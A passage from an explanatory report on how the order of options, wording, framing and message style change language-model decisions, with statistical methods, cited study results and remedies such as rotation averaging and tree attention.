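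A researcher who can run each variant only once can still use McNemar's test to check whether decisions tend to change in one direction across many cases. Suppose 40 out of 200 applicants get different decisions, with 30 refused only when debts are listed first and 10 refused only when income is listed first. If order had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 450 tests. The test can miss effects that help some applicants and hurt as many others.

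Measured baselines vary widely between decisions and between models. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on each of sixteen invented patients, and 8.7% of pairs of runs disagreed. Disagreement was 2.2% on sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% on advising caution with controlled drugs. The agent had no criteria for the second decision, so some of the disagreement may come from a vague question. Across six models, average disagreement ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a baseline measured on one model cannot be used for another.

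Subtracting the rating changes that occur when the same instruction is repeated can reverse which model appears more sensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense*, models rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. When the researchers reworded the instruction, DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its rating for 38.4% of the summaries and Claude Haiku for 20.8%. When they repeated the identical instruction, DeepSeek still changed 33% of its ratings and Haiku only 0.2%. Rewording therefore added 5.4 percentage points for DeepSeek and 20.6 for Haiku.

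Even the corrected DeepSeek figure may be misleading. If a judge often changes its verdict when the same prompt is repeated, rewording the prompt can't lower its agreement much further, so noise can hide sensitivity to wording. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions about a judge on any task where it repeats its verdict less than 90% of the time.

### How many repeats, and how sure?

A baseline from one pair of runs is unreliable. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compared three runs of the same question set, restarting the serving software each time. One pair of runs differed on 25 questions (0.74% of the set) and another on 62 (1.83%). The paper recommends at least three runs.

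The timing of the runs matters too. If the investigator ran all the debts-first requests in the morning and all the income-first requests in the afternoon, a model update at noon could produce the whole gap. Alternating between the two versions avoids this. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) measured its baseline by sending each of 50 prompts 30 times within one day, with the different models' runs mixed.

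Each repeat must also be a new response from the model. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of repeated judgments were at first exact copies, because a service between the researcher and the models had stored the first response and returned it again. If this had gone unnoticed, the judges would have seemed almost perfectly consistent.

Running each wording too few times can exaggerate the effect of wording. Suppose two wordings each produce refusals half the time, and a researcher runs each one twice. The observed refusal rates will differ 62.5% of the time, even though the wording has no effect. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, remove this error by counting how often separate runs agree instead of comparing observed rates. They checked the method by labelling identical prompts as different wordings, so the true effect was zero.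 With two runs each, the uncorrected measure gave an effect of 0.041 and the corrected one gave −0.005. In another test, the correction reversed which of two LLM judges appeared more sensitive to wording.

A stricter approach runs each variant twice and counts a flip only if each variant gives the same answer both times and the two variants' answers differ. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) applied such a rule to a question-answering system before and after a change in the size of the document collection it searched. Of 400 questions from one set, 40 met the rule. According to the paper, this rule can miss shifts in probability. In the loan example, it would register a flip only 26% of the time, despite the 44-point gap. The rule can also count chance differences as flips. Two variants that each refuse half the time would meet it in 12.5% of tests.

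The 95% confidence interval for the gap in the loan example is about 32 to 56 points with 100 runs per version, and would be roughly 6 to 82 with ten. Both intervals are for a single applicant, and running her application more times would not show how often order affects other people. A claim about the bank's system therefore requires testing many different applications.

Researchers often estimate that second kind of uncertainty with a bootstrap. They redraw the list of cases at random thousands of times, allowing repeats, and measure how much the result varies. Each redraw must keep all runs of a case together, because they are not independent evidence about how the system treats other cases. Models from the same company aren't fully independent either, and seven of the 25 judges in *JudgeSense* came from one vendor. Rewording reduced average agreement on all four of the benchmark's tasks,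 but once the researchers allowed for shared vendors, the loss clearly exceeded their 2-point threshold on only two.

A study that fails to find an important effect of an input can conclude that there is none only if it defines a range of shifts too small to matter and shows that the whole interval for the effect falls within that range. *The Paradox of Robustness* uses a range of ±3 points, and its interval for the effect of the stories runs from −1.7 to +1.4. Such a result concerns the average shift, so individual cases could still shift in opposite directions.

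### Dividing the variation by source

Two judges can have the same average preference but vary in different ways. Feng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two judges each prefer candidate A half the time. The first picks at random under every prompt, while the second always picks A under half the prompts and always picks B under the other half. Repeating one prompt would reveal the first judge's inconsistency, but the second's would appear only when the prompt changed.

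Lowering the temperature can make a system more like the second judge. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical requests got different verdicts fell from 35.4% to 0.6%, while the part of the disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1 percentage points to 5.4.

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, divides variation among its sources. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the topic, the marker and chance, and researchers can estimate the variance component for each if several markers grade several essays by every pupil. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts this to language models. The score for one answer is

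Y = μ + α_i + φ_v + τ_h + λ_m + interactions + ε + ρ

μ is the overall average. The next four terms are the effects of the case i, the wording v, the temperature h and the model m, which may be the system under test or a judge that scores it. The interaction terms capture the effects of combinations, such as a wording that changes the verdict only on some cases. The last two terms are leftover variation, and ρ represents differences between repeats.

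If a study averages over N cases, V wordings, M judges and R repeats, the main parts of the variance of its average score are

σ²_case/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_judge/M + σ²_case×wording/(NV) + σ²_case×judge/(NM) + σ²_wording×judge/(VM) + σ²_repeat/(NVMR)

The second and third terms do not contain N, so adding cases cannot reduce the error from using a single wording or a single judge.

Suppose a bank estimates its model's approval rate with one prompt, and equally good prompts would give rates that vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 10,000 applications, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about ±1 point, but accounting for the choice of prompt widens it to about ±6. More applications would narrow the reported interval only around that one prompt's rate. Messing ran a simulation with Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of AI answers. At 2,000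 comparisons, intervals from a single judge and prompt that should have contained the target value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time.

Wording explained little in two of Messing's tests. The first used three judges to rate the safety of 141 AI responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and disagreements between judges over particular responses accounted for 16.7%. The overall effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5%, but wording affected some judges differently from others, and this interaction accounted for 12.4%.

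The second test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key, so it needed no judge. Differences between questions explained about 80% of the variance, and all the terms involving wording together explained 2.7%. Average accuracy under the four wordings ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%.

These percentages describe the variance of an average. In the safety test, individual responses differed greatly between repeats, but these differences contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average because they mostly cancelled out. They can't cancel out for the loan applicant, who gets a single decision from one model, wording and run.

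Anand applies the same theory to comparisons between AI systems. Reliability here means the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the systems. Some judges favour particular systems, and asking more questions cannot remove that error if there is only one judge. On the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, Anand estimates that one current judge could reach a reliability of at most 0.798 when it scores answers. When the judge instead chooses between two answers and sees each pair in both orders, the estimated limit rises to 0.986.

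Some statistics called reliability don't measure how reliable the judge is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a standard coefficient of internal consistency of 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on short answers and 0.5231 for the error-free answer key. The low value therefore reflected the set of answers far more than the judge's mistakes. Zhu also warns against using agreement between repeated runs of one prompt to measure sensitivity to wording, which requires changing the wording.

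The choice of questions creates uncertainty even when the wording is fixed. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, separates two meanings of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is performance on all similar questions. For the bank, the first would be accuracy on 500 past applications and the second accuracy on future applications of the same kind. Generalised accuracy is less certain, because a different 500 applications might have given a different result.

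The NIST researchers tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and fitted generalised linear mixed models, which are regressions that can handle right-or-wrong answers and treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, a group of AI models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table questions, they were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question, which the two averages alone would not show. The method can measure sensitivity to wording only if evaluators also vary the wording.

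### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Some apparent changes in a model's answers are scoring errors. A scoring program that checks for "B" may mark "the second option" as wrong. Another common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, without having it write an answer. Under either method, a new prompt can lower the score without making the model worse at the task.

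*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such methods produced much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. The team tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it from option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they let the model write its answers and had another model judge whether each matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

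This is strong evidence that the scoring method caused the largest swings on that benchmark. Messing's results support this conclusion. A fifth MMLU wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the system cut off many replies before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that wording, but counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

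In a deployed system, though, the program that reads the model's reply helps determine the decision. If the bank's software finds the word "approve" in "I cannot approve this loan" and records an approval, the error affects a real applicant. A study of the bank's system should therefore count such errors, even though a study of the language model alone can discard them.

Better scoring doesn't remove all the sensitivity to wording. When Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of answers, the answer was consistently right or consistently wrong across all twelve templates for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the result, though Hua and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that templates matter little. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the answers were consistent for 52%. A single change of wording would affect fewer questions,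 because two templates would disagree less often than twelve.

Later work has tested the judges themselves. *JudgeSense* allows only a few fixed answers, which makes misreading less likely, and subtracts the repeat baseline. Among judges with good repeatability, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 points for ratings of coherence, 5.7 for checks of factual accuracy, 4.5 for choices between two responses and 3.4 for choices between two passages. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two judges on ten questions, 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts. The judge's more frequent verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. The sample is small, and the changes tended to affect borderline questions.

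Hua and colleagues are probably right that average scores are steadier than earlier studies suggested. But the later results indicate that some individual verdicts still depend on wording, and an applicant would complain about their own verdict rather than the average.

### Steady averages and stable mistakes

Suppose a bank tests two prompts on 1,000 past applications and finds that each is 90% accurate. If the first prompt gets 100 applications wrong and the second gets a different 100 wrong, the two prompts produce different decisions for 200 applicants. The bank could justify either prompt by its accuracy, but its choice would determine the decisions for those 200 applicants.

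*From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) calls this variability prompt multiplicity. The term extends the older idea of model multiplicity, in which several models with similar accuracy make conflicting predictions about the same people. Ganesh and colleagues tested language models for false statements and found inconsistency above 50% on several benchmarks where earlier work had reported stable accuracy.

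Technical changes can have the same effect. *Exact on Paper* tested two ways of saving memory by storing some of a model's numbers in eight bits. Both passed the paper's accuracy test, which allowed accuracy to change by up to one percentage point, but failed its flip test, which allowed the flip rate to exceed the repeat baseline by at most half a percentage point.

Stable decisions can also be wrong. Riasat ran each model ten times on every version of the gene task and compared the results with those of a standard statistical program. One version asked for 20 genes near the borderline of significance, and each of the three models gave its own list unchanged in all ten runs, for a repeat baseline of zero. Gemini 3's list matched the reference completely, GPT-5.2's had an overlap of 0.14, and Claude Opus 4.5's had no genes in common with it. Reruns alone would not have distinguished the correct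 list from the wrong ones. In another version, Claude Opus 4.5 listed 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

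## How much do decisions depend on the order of options?

Option order is one of the easiest incidental inputs to test, because shuffling a list leaves the options themselves unchanged. Huang and colleagues point out that software often takes the order from a registry of tools or the layout of a web page, so anyone who controls that source can influence the answer. They cite TypeSafe's documentation for Jev, according to which models are often biased towards the first option, so users should test whether a different order changes the answer.

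### Ten decision models under their worst order

Liu and colleagues tested Jev, OpenAI's Decisions API and eight open models, the largest about sixteen times the size of the smallest. The models answered exam questions, sorted requests into categories and chose the next item to click on a web page. The researchers compared each model's average accuracy with its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it got right in every tested order.

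Every model lost accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark with up to ten options per question, the worst order left the models with between 35.8% and 86.5% of their average accuracy. The table shows results for three of the models on MMLU-Pro and on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant.

| Model | Test | Options | Average accuracy | Right in every tested order | Pairs of orders with different answers |
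|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoth 27B | MMLU-Pro | 10 | 77.3% | 66.9% | 11.4% |
| Jev | MMLU-Pro | 10 | 81.3% | 69.8% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | MMLU-Pro | 10 | 56.2% | 35.1% | 37.9% |
| Mammoth 27B | CLINC150 | 151 | 95.6% | 93.0% | 1.1% |
| Jev | CLINC150 | 151 | 88.3% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | CLINC150 | 151 | 85.6% | 37.8% | 13.5% |

The last two columns can differ widely for the same model. On CLINC150, the Decisions API got only 37.8% of requests right in all 151 orders, but a pair of those orders gave different answers only 13.5% of the time. A request fails the worst-case measure if just one of the 151 orders gives a wrong answer. A real request presents the options in one order, so the pairwise figure is a better guide to how often reshuffling them would change someone's result.

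To test the effect of the number of options, Liu and colleagues used the same 200 CLINC150 requests and added wrong categories. The Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44.2% with 151. Some of this drop comes from the test itself, which used 4 orders for 4 options and 151 orders for 151. If each order independently had a 1% chance of producing an error, 96% of questions would have no errors across 4 orders, but only 22% would have none across 151.

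Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling each question once, whatever the number of options. The flip rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with twenty on bank customers' queries, and from 5.3% to 18.7% on posts to internet newsgroups. Longer lists therefore make answers less stable, though the effect is smaller than in the worst-case figures.

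Difficulty can matter more than length. The next table shows the share of answers that changed when the options were shuffled once. Typed Decisions is a set of short decision questions. The average covers five benchmarks.

| Model | Typed Decisions (4–5 options) | MMLU-Pro (10 options) | Bank queries (20 options) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.5% | 7.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Mercury Decide | 9.8% | 22.3% | 3.7% | 9.8% |
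| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 11.5% | 31.9% | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 44.4% | 17.0% | 22.8% |

All five models changed more answers on the ten-option exam questions than on the twenty-option bank queries. GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer whenever Huang and colleagues repeated an identical request, so all of its changes came from the order of the options. Some of Jev's changes probably came only from repeating the request.

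### Several decisions in a row

Small effects of option order add up when a task takes several decisions. Liu and colleagues used 190 web tasks of at least five steps, such as finding and booking something on a site, and counted a task as successful only if the model had chosen correctly at every step so far. With the options in the worst order, Mammoth, the steadiest model in their other tests, kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. That is close to the 55% that would remain after five separate losses of the same size (0.888^5). Eight of the ten models kept less than half by the fifth step.

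At each step the model saw the correct earlier actions, even if it had chosen wrongly, so the test leaves out the further damage a wrong click would do in real use. These figures are also relative to a low baseline, because Mammoth completed only 14.2% of the full 300 tasks on average.

### Close cases change most

In the log-odds example, a nudge reversed only the close decision. Huang and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way by asking each model a separate yes-or-no question about whether each option was the correct answer. The model never saw a list, so these judgments could not depend on order. The researchers then compared how certain the judgments were with the effect of shuffling a list of twenty options.

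As expected, shuffling the options in this solo test changed Qwen3-8B's answers more often in close cases. It changed more than a third of answers when the model gave its top option a probability below 0.8, 30% when that probability was between 0.8 and 0.9, roughly 17% when it was between 0.9 and 0.999, and 7% when it was 0.999 or higher.

However, a bank would have trouble spotting the decisions that depend on order. When the model was given the whole list at once, its average probability for its chosen answer was high in all of these groups, between 93% and 99.5%. A rule that sends low-confidence decisions to a human reviewer would therefore miss many of the order-dependent ones.

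A preference for certain positions doesn't explain everything either. In more than 90% of flips, at least one of the two conflicting answers was among the model's top three in the solo test. But when Huang and colleagues kept those three in place and shuffled only the other seventeen, 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers changed, compared with 14.0% when they shuffled only the top three. Moving options that the model had almost ruled out therefore affected its choice among the top ones.

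Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after estimating how much a model favoured each place in the list and dividing that preference out of its answers. With this correction, the accuracy lost under the worst order rose from 10.4 points to 12.5. They infer that most of the sensitivity depends on the particular question, so a single correction for all questions cannot fix it.

### Hiring, kidneys and grading

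The questions in these benchmarks have an agreed right answer, and no loan or patient's treatment depends on the results. When a model chooses between people, there is often no agreed right answer. Studies of such choices mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, so their numbers are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession and asked which candidate was more suitable. Across about 30,700 decisions in 70 professions, the models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one of the 22 models chose the first candidate more often, and one chose the second more often. The models also favoured women, but less strongly, choosing them 56.9% of the time.

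These figures also imply a minimum flip rate. Suppose a recruiter shows every pair in both orders. Let x be the share of pairs in which the model picks whoever comes first both times, and y the share in which it picks whoever comes second both times. In all other pairs it picks the same person twice, so the first place wins at a rate of

0.5 + (x − y)/2

A rate of 63.5% gives x − y = 0.27, so reversing the order would change the chosen candidate in at least 27% of pairs. The CVs were synthetic and closely matched, and the figure would probably be lower if the candidates differed more clearly. In a separate report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) found that most models also favoured the first-listed person in other choices with a favourable outcome.

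Choosing whoever comes first might be harmless if the model has no preference between the candidates, since it has to break the tie somehow. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested this explanation in *Fragile Preferences* on three small models that are now old. At temperature 0, order often decided the choice completely. They then repeated each comparison many times in both orders at temperature 1, to see whether the model chose one candidate more often overall. In one case it chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other, which suggests an underlying preference. So at temperature 0, the order could make the model pick the résumé it chose less often at temperature 1.

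Yin and colleagues found that the models favoured the first of two strong candidates but the second of two weak ones. Because the direction of the effect changed with the candidates' quality, a recruiter could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed bonus for first place.

Models that grade other models' answers can instead favor the answer that comes later. In *New Report Reveals The Quiet Biases Built Into AI Models*, Turner describes tests by the engineer James Padolsey in which models such as GPT-4.1 picked the second of two responses about 61% of the time. When the models scored one text on several criteria, they tended to give the last criterion a lower score.

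In an earlier test of grading from *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini which of two answers a person would prefer. Shuffling the answers lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.56 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't prevent the drop, as shuffling then lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.48.

Telling a model to ignore the order of options does not reliably stop order from affecting its choice. Columbia Business School reports that Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia found a preference for the first option even when the prompt said order did not matter. In one of Padolsey's tests, an instruction meant to reduce position bias made the model favour the second response even more.

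The medical evidence comes from simplified dilemmas. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models fourteen choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. When the researchers described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in five of the fourteen choices, GPT-4o changed one and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed none.

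All of these changes were in choices between patients with different numbers of dependents. The models' choices differed on whether dependents counted for or against a patient, but mostly favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. This fits the finding that order matters most when a model has no firm preference. Fourteen choices are too few to estimate how often order would change real allocation decisions, which also follow medical rules that the dilemmas leave out.

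A model's choices can change under one kind of reordering but not another. Gemini 2.0 Flash kept all its preferences when the two patients swapped places, but it changed its preferred patient in six of the fourteen questions when Dickerson and colleagues shuffled the order of the questions. The models could see their earlier questions and answers, so these could affect later choices.

### Three options, worked through

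Suppose a bank's decision model can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to an underwriter. The model scores each option and picks the one with the highest score. Based on the content of the case alone, "approve" scores 1.0, "refuse" 0.85 and "refer" 0.2. Whichever option is listed first gains 0.5. "Refuse" gains another 0.3 when it comes directly after "approve", an effect invented here to show how neighbouring options can affect each other.

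| Order | Approve | Refuse | Refer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve, refuse, refer | 1.50 | 1.15 | 0.20 | approve |
| refuse, refer, approve | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.20 | refuse |
| refer, approve, refuse | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.70 | refuse |
| *Average of these three* | 1.17 | 1.22 | 0.37 | refuse |
| approve, refer, refuse | 1.50 | 0.85 | 0.20 | approve |
| refer, refuse, approve | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 | approve |
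| refuse, approve, refer | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.20 | refuse |
| *Average of these three* | 1.17 | 1.02 | 0.37 | approve |

**Averaging over rotations.** The bank moves the first option to the end of the list, asks again, and repeats until every option has been in every place. It then averages each option's log probabilities, which gives the same ranking as averaging the scores above. Each option gets the bonus for first place exactly once, so the bonus cancels out.

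Rotating a list doesn't cancel the effect of neighbouring options, because it mostly preserves which option follows which. A bank that rotates "approve, refuse, refer" ends up refusing the applicant, while one that rotates "approve, refer, refuse" ends up approving. If both banks averaged all six orders, they would approve the applicant, by 1.17 to 1.12.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, averaging over rotations cut GPT-6 Luna's flip rate from 13.2% to 6.6% and Jev's from 5.3% to 2.2%. It also raised their average accuracy by 1.8 and 0.9 points, respectively. But the computation required grows quickly with the number of options, since a model must read a list of twenty options twenty times.

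Huang and colleagues propose a method called Runoff, in which the model first scores each option on its own. Runoff ranks the options by score and shortlists them from the top until the shortlist holds at least 99% of the probability and includes at least three options. The model then compares the shortlisted options in every rotation of that ranking, and the software averages the results. For a shortlist of three options ranked a, b, c, the lists are always (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b), whatever order the bank started with.

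With only three options, all of them stay on the shortlist. If the solo scores rank them as approve, refuse, refer, the bank always gets the upper half of the table and refuses. Runoff gives the same answer whatever the order in the bank's template, but it does not guarantee that the answer is right. In this case, the decision is still the opposite of the one that all six orders would give.

The guarantee also requires that the model give identical answers to identical requests and that no solo scores tie. Runoff eliminated GPT-6 Luna's flips but left Jev with 0.9% and Mercury Decide with 1.4%. Its accuracy was close to that of averaging over rotations on most tests, but up to 3.6 points lower on MMLU-Pro, where the shortlist more often left out the correct answer.

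Huang and colleagues also put Runoff into an agent that operates a computer and often has to choose among about 110 items on the screen. With Runoff, the agent solved 27 of 316 tasks instead of 21 when it used one model, and 14 instead of 9 when it used a smaller one. They ran each version only once, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

A language model normally processes options as one continuous text, so earlier options can affect how it processes later ones. Tree attention changes this inside the model by making each option a separate branch that starts directly after the application. When the model processes "refuse", it can use the application but not the words "approve" or "refer". All branches start at the same numbered position, and a final step compares them.

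In the example, no option comes first or follows another, so both order effects disappear and only the content scores remain. Order can then affect the answer only through rounding. Liu and colleagues found that the order changed their smaller model's answer in at most 0.06% of comparisons, and in none when they used more precise arithmetic.

### What the remedies cost

Liu and colleagues applied all these methods to the same small model. In the table, accuracy is the average over three test sets that differ from the training data, and time is the median per question.

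| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy lost under the worst order | Time with 10 options | Time with 151 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reading | 59.5% | 12.4 points | 36 ms | 41 ms |
| Averaging 8 random orders | 60.5% | 4.4 points | 81 ms | 268 ms |
| Averaging over rotations | 60.5% | 5.0 points | 90 ms | 4,785 ms |
| Runoff | 60.3% | 0 | 138 ms | 2,768 ms |
| Reading each option without the question | 48.8% | 0 | 39 ms | 170 ms |
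| Tree attention, no retraining | 58.6% | 0 | 39 ms | 44 ms |
| Tree attention, trained | 59.0% | 0 | 39 ms | 44 ms |

A model that reads each option without the question is unaffected by the order of the options, but it loses too much information. When asked which item is not an electromagnetic wave, one such model chose X-rays instead of sound. It scored 44.4% on questions with a negation like this, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

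Huang and colleagues found Runoff about four times as fast as averaging over rotations when Qwen3-8B chose among twenty options, but slightly slower with three to six. In Liu and colleagues' test, it was also slower with ten options. On CLINC150, their small model shortlisted an average of about 97 of the 151 options, so Runoff could save little time.

Another remedy, training models on shuffled lists, helped little. Across all seven test sets, two passes through the training data reduced the loss under the worst order from 10.4 points to 9.8. Two more passes reduced it to 9.5 but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tests.

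Tree attention has the best results in this comparison, but they come from one family of models. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which isolating the options tended to reduce accuracy, because the model can no longer compare them as it reads. Liu and colleagues' trained version matched the ordinary model's average accuracy of 67.9% across all seven test sets, but each training step took about 20% longer.

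Only someone who controls the model's internals, usually the developer, can add tree attention. A bank that rents a hosted model can still change the requests it sends. With three options, it can average the results over all six orders. This takes six requests, the same number as Runoff, and the result doesn't depend on which order the bank started with. At Jev's price, the six requests would cost less than a tenth of a cent per applicant.

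None of these methods, as tested, would fix the original loan example, where the investigator reordered the facts in the file, not the options. The bank could also average over different orders of the facts. For the decision model imagined earlier, the refusal probabilities of 0.62 and 0.18 average 0.40, so the bank would approve the applicant under either template. A real file has far more than two facts, so the bank could average over only a sample of the possible orders. It would also have to keep some facts in sequence, such as a missed payment and the later repayment, because their order is relevant to the decision.

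## How much do decisions depend on wording, framing and style?

A bank can test all six orders of a list of three options, but nobody can test every way of wording an application. Researchers instead pick one kind of change and measure its effect. Some kinds change almost no decisions, while others change about a third of them.

### The same odds as a gain or a loss

A bank's prompt could say that an applicant has an 88% chance of repaying or a 12% chance of not repaying. Both describe the same fact, and the choice between them is called framing.

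Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, built a test of this kind called FrameBench-HPS. It contains 240 invented decisions about health, money, education and careers, and legal rights. Each decision appears with four different chances of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), and each chance is worded as a gain, as a loss and neutrally, for a total of 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered each prompt with yes, no or uncertain, at temperature 0.

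The gain and loss wordings produced different recommendations in 32.4% of comparisons, but the answer switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of comparisons. In 98% of the changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording.

How much this matters depends on what a deployer does with "uncertain" answers. If a bank sends uncertain cases to an underwriter and refuses the ones marked "no", some applicants would miss out on a human review because of the loss wording.

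Random variation between repeated runs explains only a small part of these changes. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the decisions in a conversational style and ran each version three times on three models. Runs with different frames disagreed 34.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for runs with the same frame.

GPT-4o-mini was the least stable of the seven models, changing 63.3% of its recommendations. The others changed between 21.6% and 33.4%, but their ranking is uncertain because it differed between tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 32.6% of its recommendations in the main test and 14.1% in the conversational one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 22.8% and 32.0%.

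The simplest remedy, stating both probabilities in the prompt, worked best. It reduced the share of changed recommendations in the conversational test from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of the repeat baseline. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself reduced the share only to 22.8%.

CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) also found that framing changed some of the judgments AI models made about investments. It tested nine OpenAI models with 900 prompts each, covering ten invented situations. In one, prompts described the same client figures as either 77% retention or 23% churn, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026). Framing most strongly affected judgments of client retention and of drawdown, an investment's fall from its peak. Defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce these effects.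 Rewriting the prompt by hand to include both the positive and the negative description helped most, and using a second model to detect and rewrite one-sided prompts also helped in most cases.

A bank should therefore put "88% repay, 12% do not" in its template rather than tell the model to ignore framing.

### "Should" and "should not"

Negation is another way to restate a question. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether someone should rob a store to pay for medical care. They presented a proposed decision for each dilemma in four forms and asked each model 30 times per form whether it agreed, for a total of nearly 40,000 decisions.

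Elkins and Chun converted the answers to a common scale, so that disagreeing with "they should not rob the store" counts as support for the robbery. For each model and dilemma, they then took the highest rate of support under any of the four forms and subtracted the lowest:

index = max P(f) − min P(f)

P(f) is the rate of support under form f. The index is 0 if the form makes no difference and 1 if it completely reverses the answer. The index averaged 0.52 overall, 0.81 for small open models, and 0.36 for both American and Chinese commercial models. Individual commercial models ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

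These figures probably overstate how often models contradict themselves. Comparing the highest and lowest of four rates picks up chance differences, so a model that answered every form by tossing a coin would get an average index of about 0.19. But in 61.9% of the combinations of model and dilemma, the forms differed by more than chance would plausibly produce.

The conversion is a more serious problem. Someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required can reject both "they should do it" and "they should not do it" without contradiction. The index counts the first rejection as opposition to the action and the second as support for it. Elkins and Chun chose dilemmas without obvious answers, where this position is reasonable.

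Converting their averages back into the original answers shows another difficulty:

| Proposed decision | Small open models disagreed | US commercial models disagreed | Chinese commercial models disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 71% | 75% | 69% |
| They should not do it | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it takes this action | 54% | 66% | 66% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it takes this action | 97% | 61% | 49% |

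Elkins and Chun suggest that the small models fail to process the word "not". But these models disagreed with most proposals in every form, so a habit of answering "disagree" would produce much the same pattern. The commercial models clearly did respond to "not". From the first form to the second, average support for the action rose from 25% to 40% in the American models and fell from 31% to 27% in the Chinese ones. These averages may understate the changes, because opposite shifts on different dilemmas would cancel out.

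Either explanation would be bad for an applicant. Suppose a bank asks a model whether it agrees that "the bank should refuse this loan". A model that habitually disagrees would approve everyone, but it would refuse everyone if the statement were "the bank should not refuse this loan".

Reasoning before answering can help. The index for Grok 4.1 was 0.48 without reasoning and 0.23 with it. But the gains were smaller in another family of models, and reasoning made the results worse on some individual dilemmas.

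### Typing errors, tone and trivia in medical requests

Patients write in different styles, and some make typing mistakes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered each of about 200 patient messages in nine ways. Some messages came from a Reddit forum, and GPT-4 had written the others for invented cancer patients. Four models, including GPT-4, answered every version three times. One of the four, the small model Llama-3-8B, then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, to visit a clinician, or to get a clinical resource.

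The table shows results for seven of the changes on the first question. All figures are percentage points above the results of rerunning the original messages. The last column uses clinicians' answers, which were available for only some messages.

| Change to the message | Advice on home care changed | Patient newly told to manage at home | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
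| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
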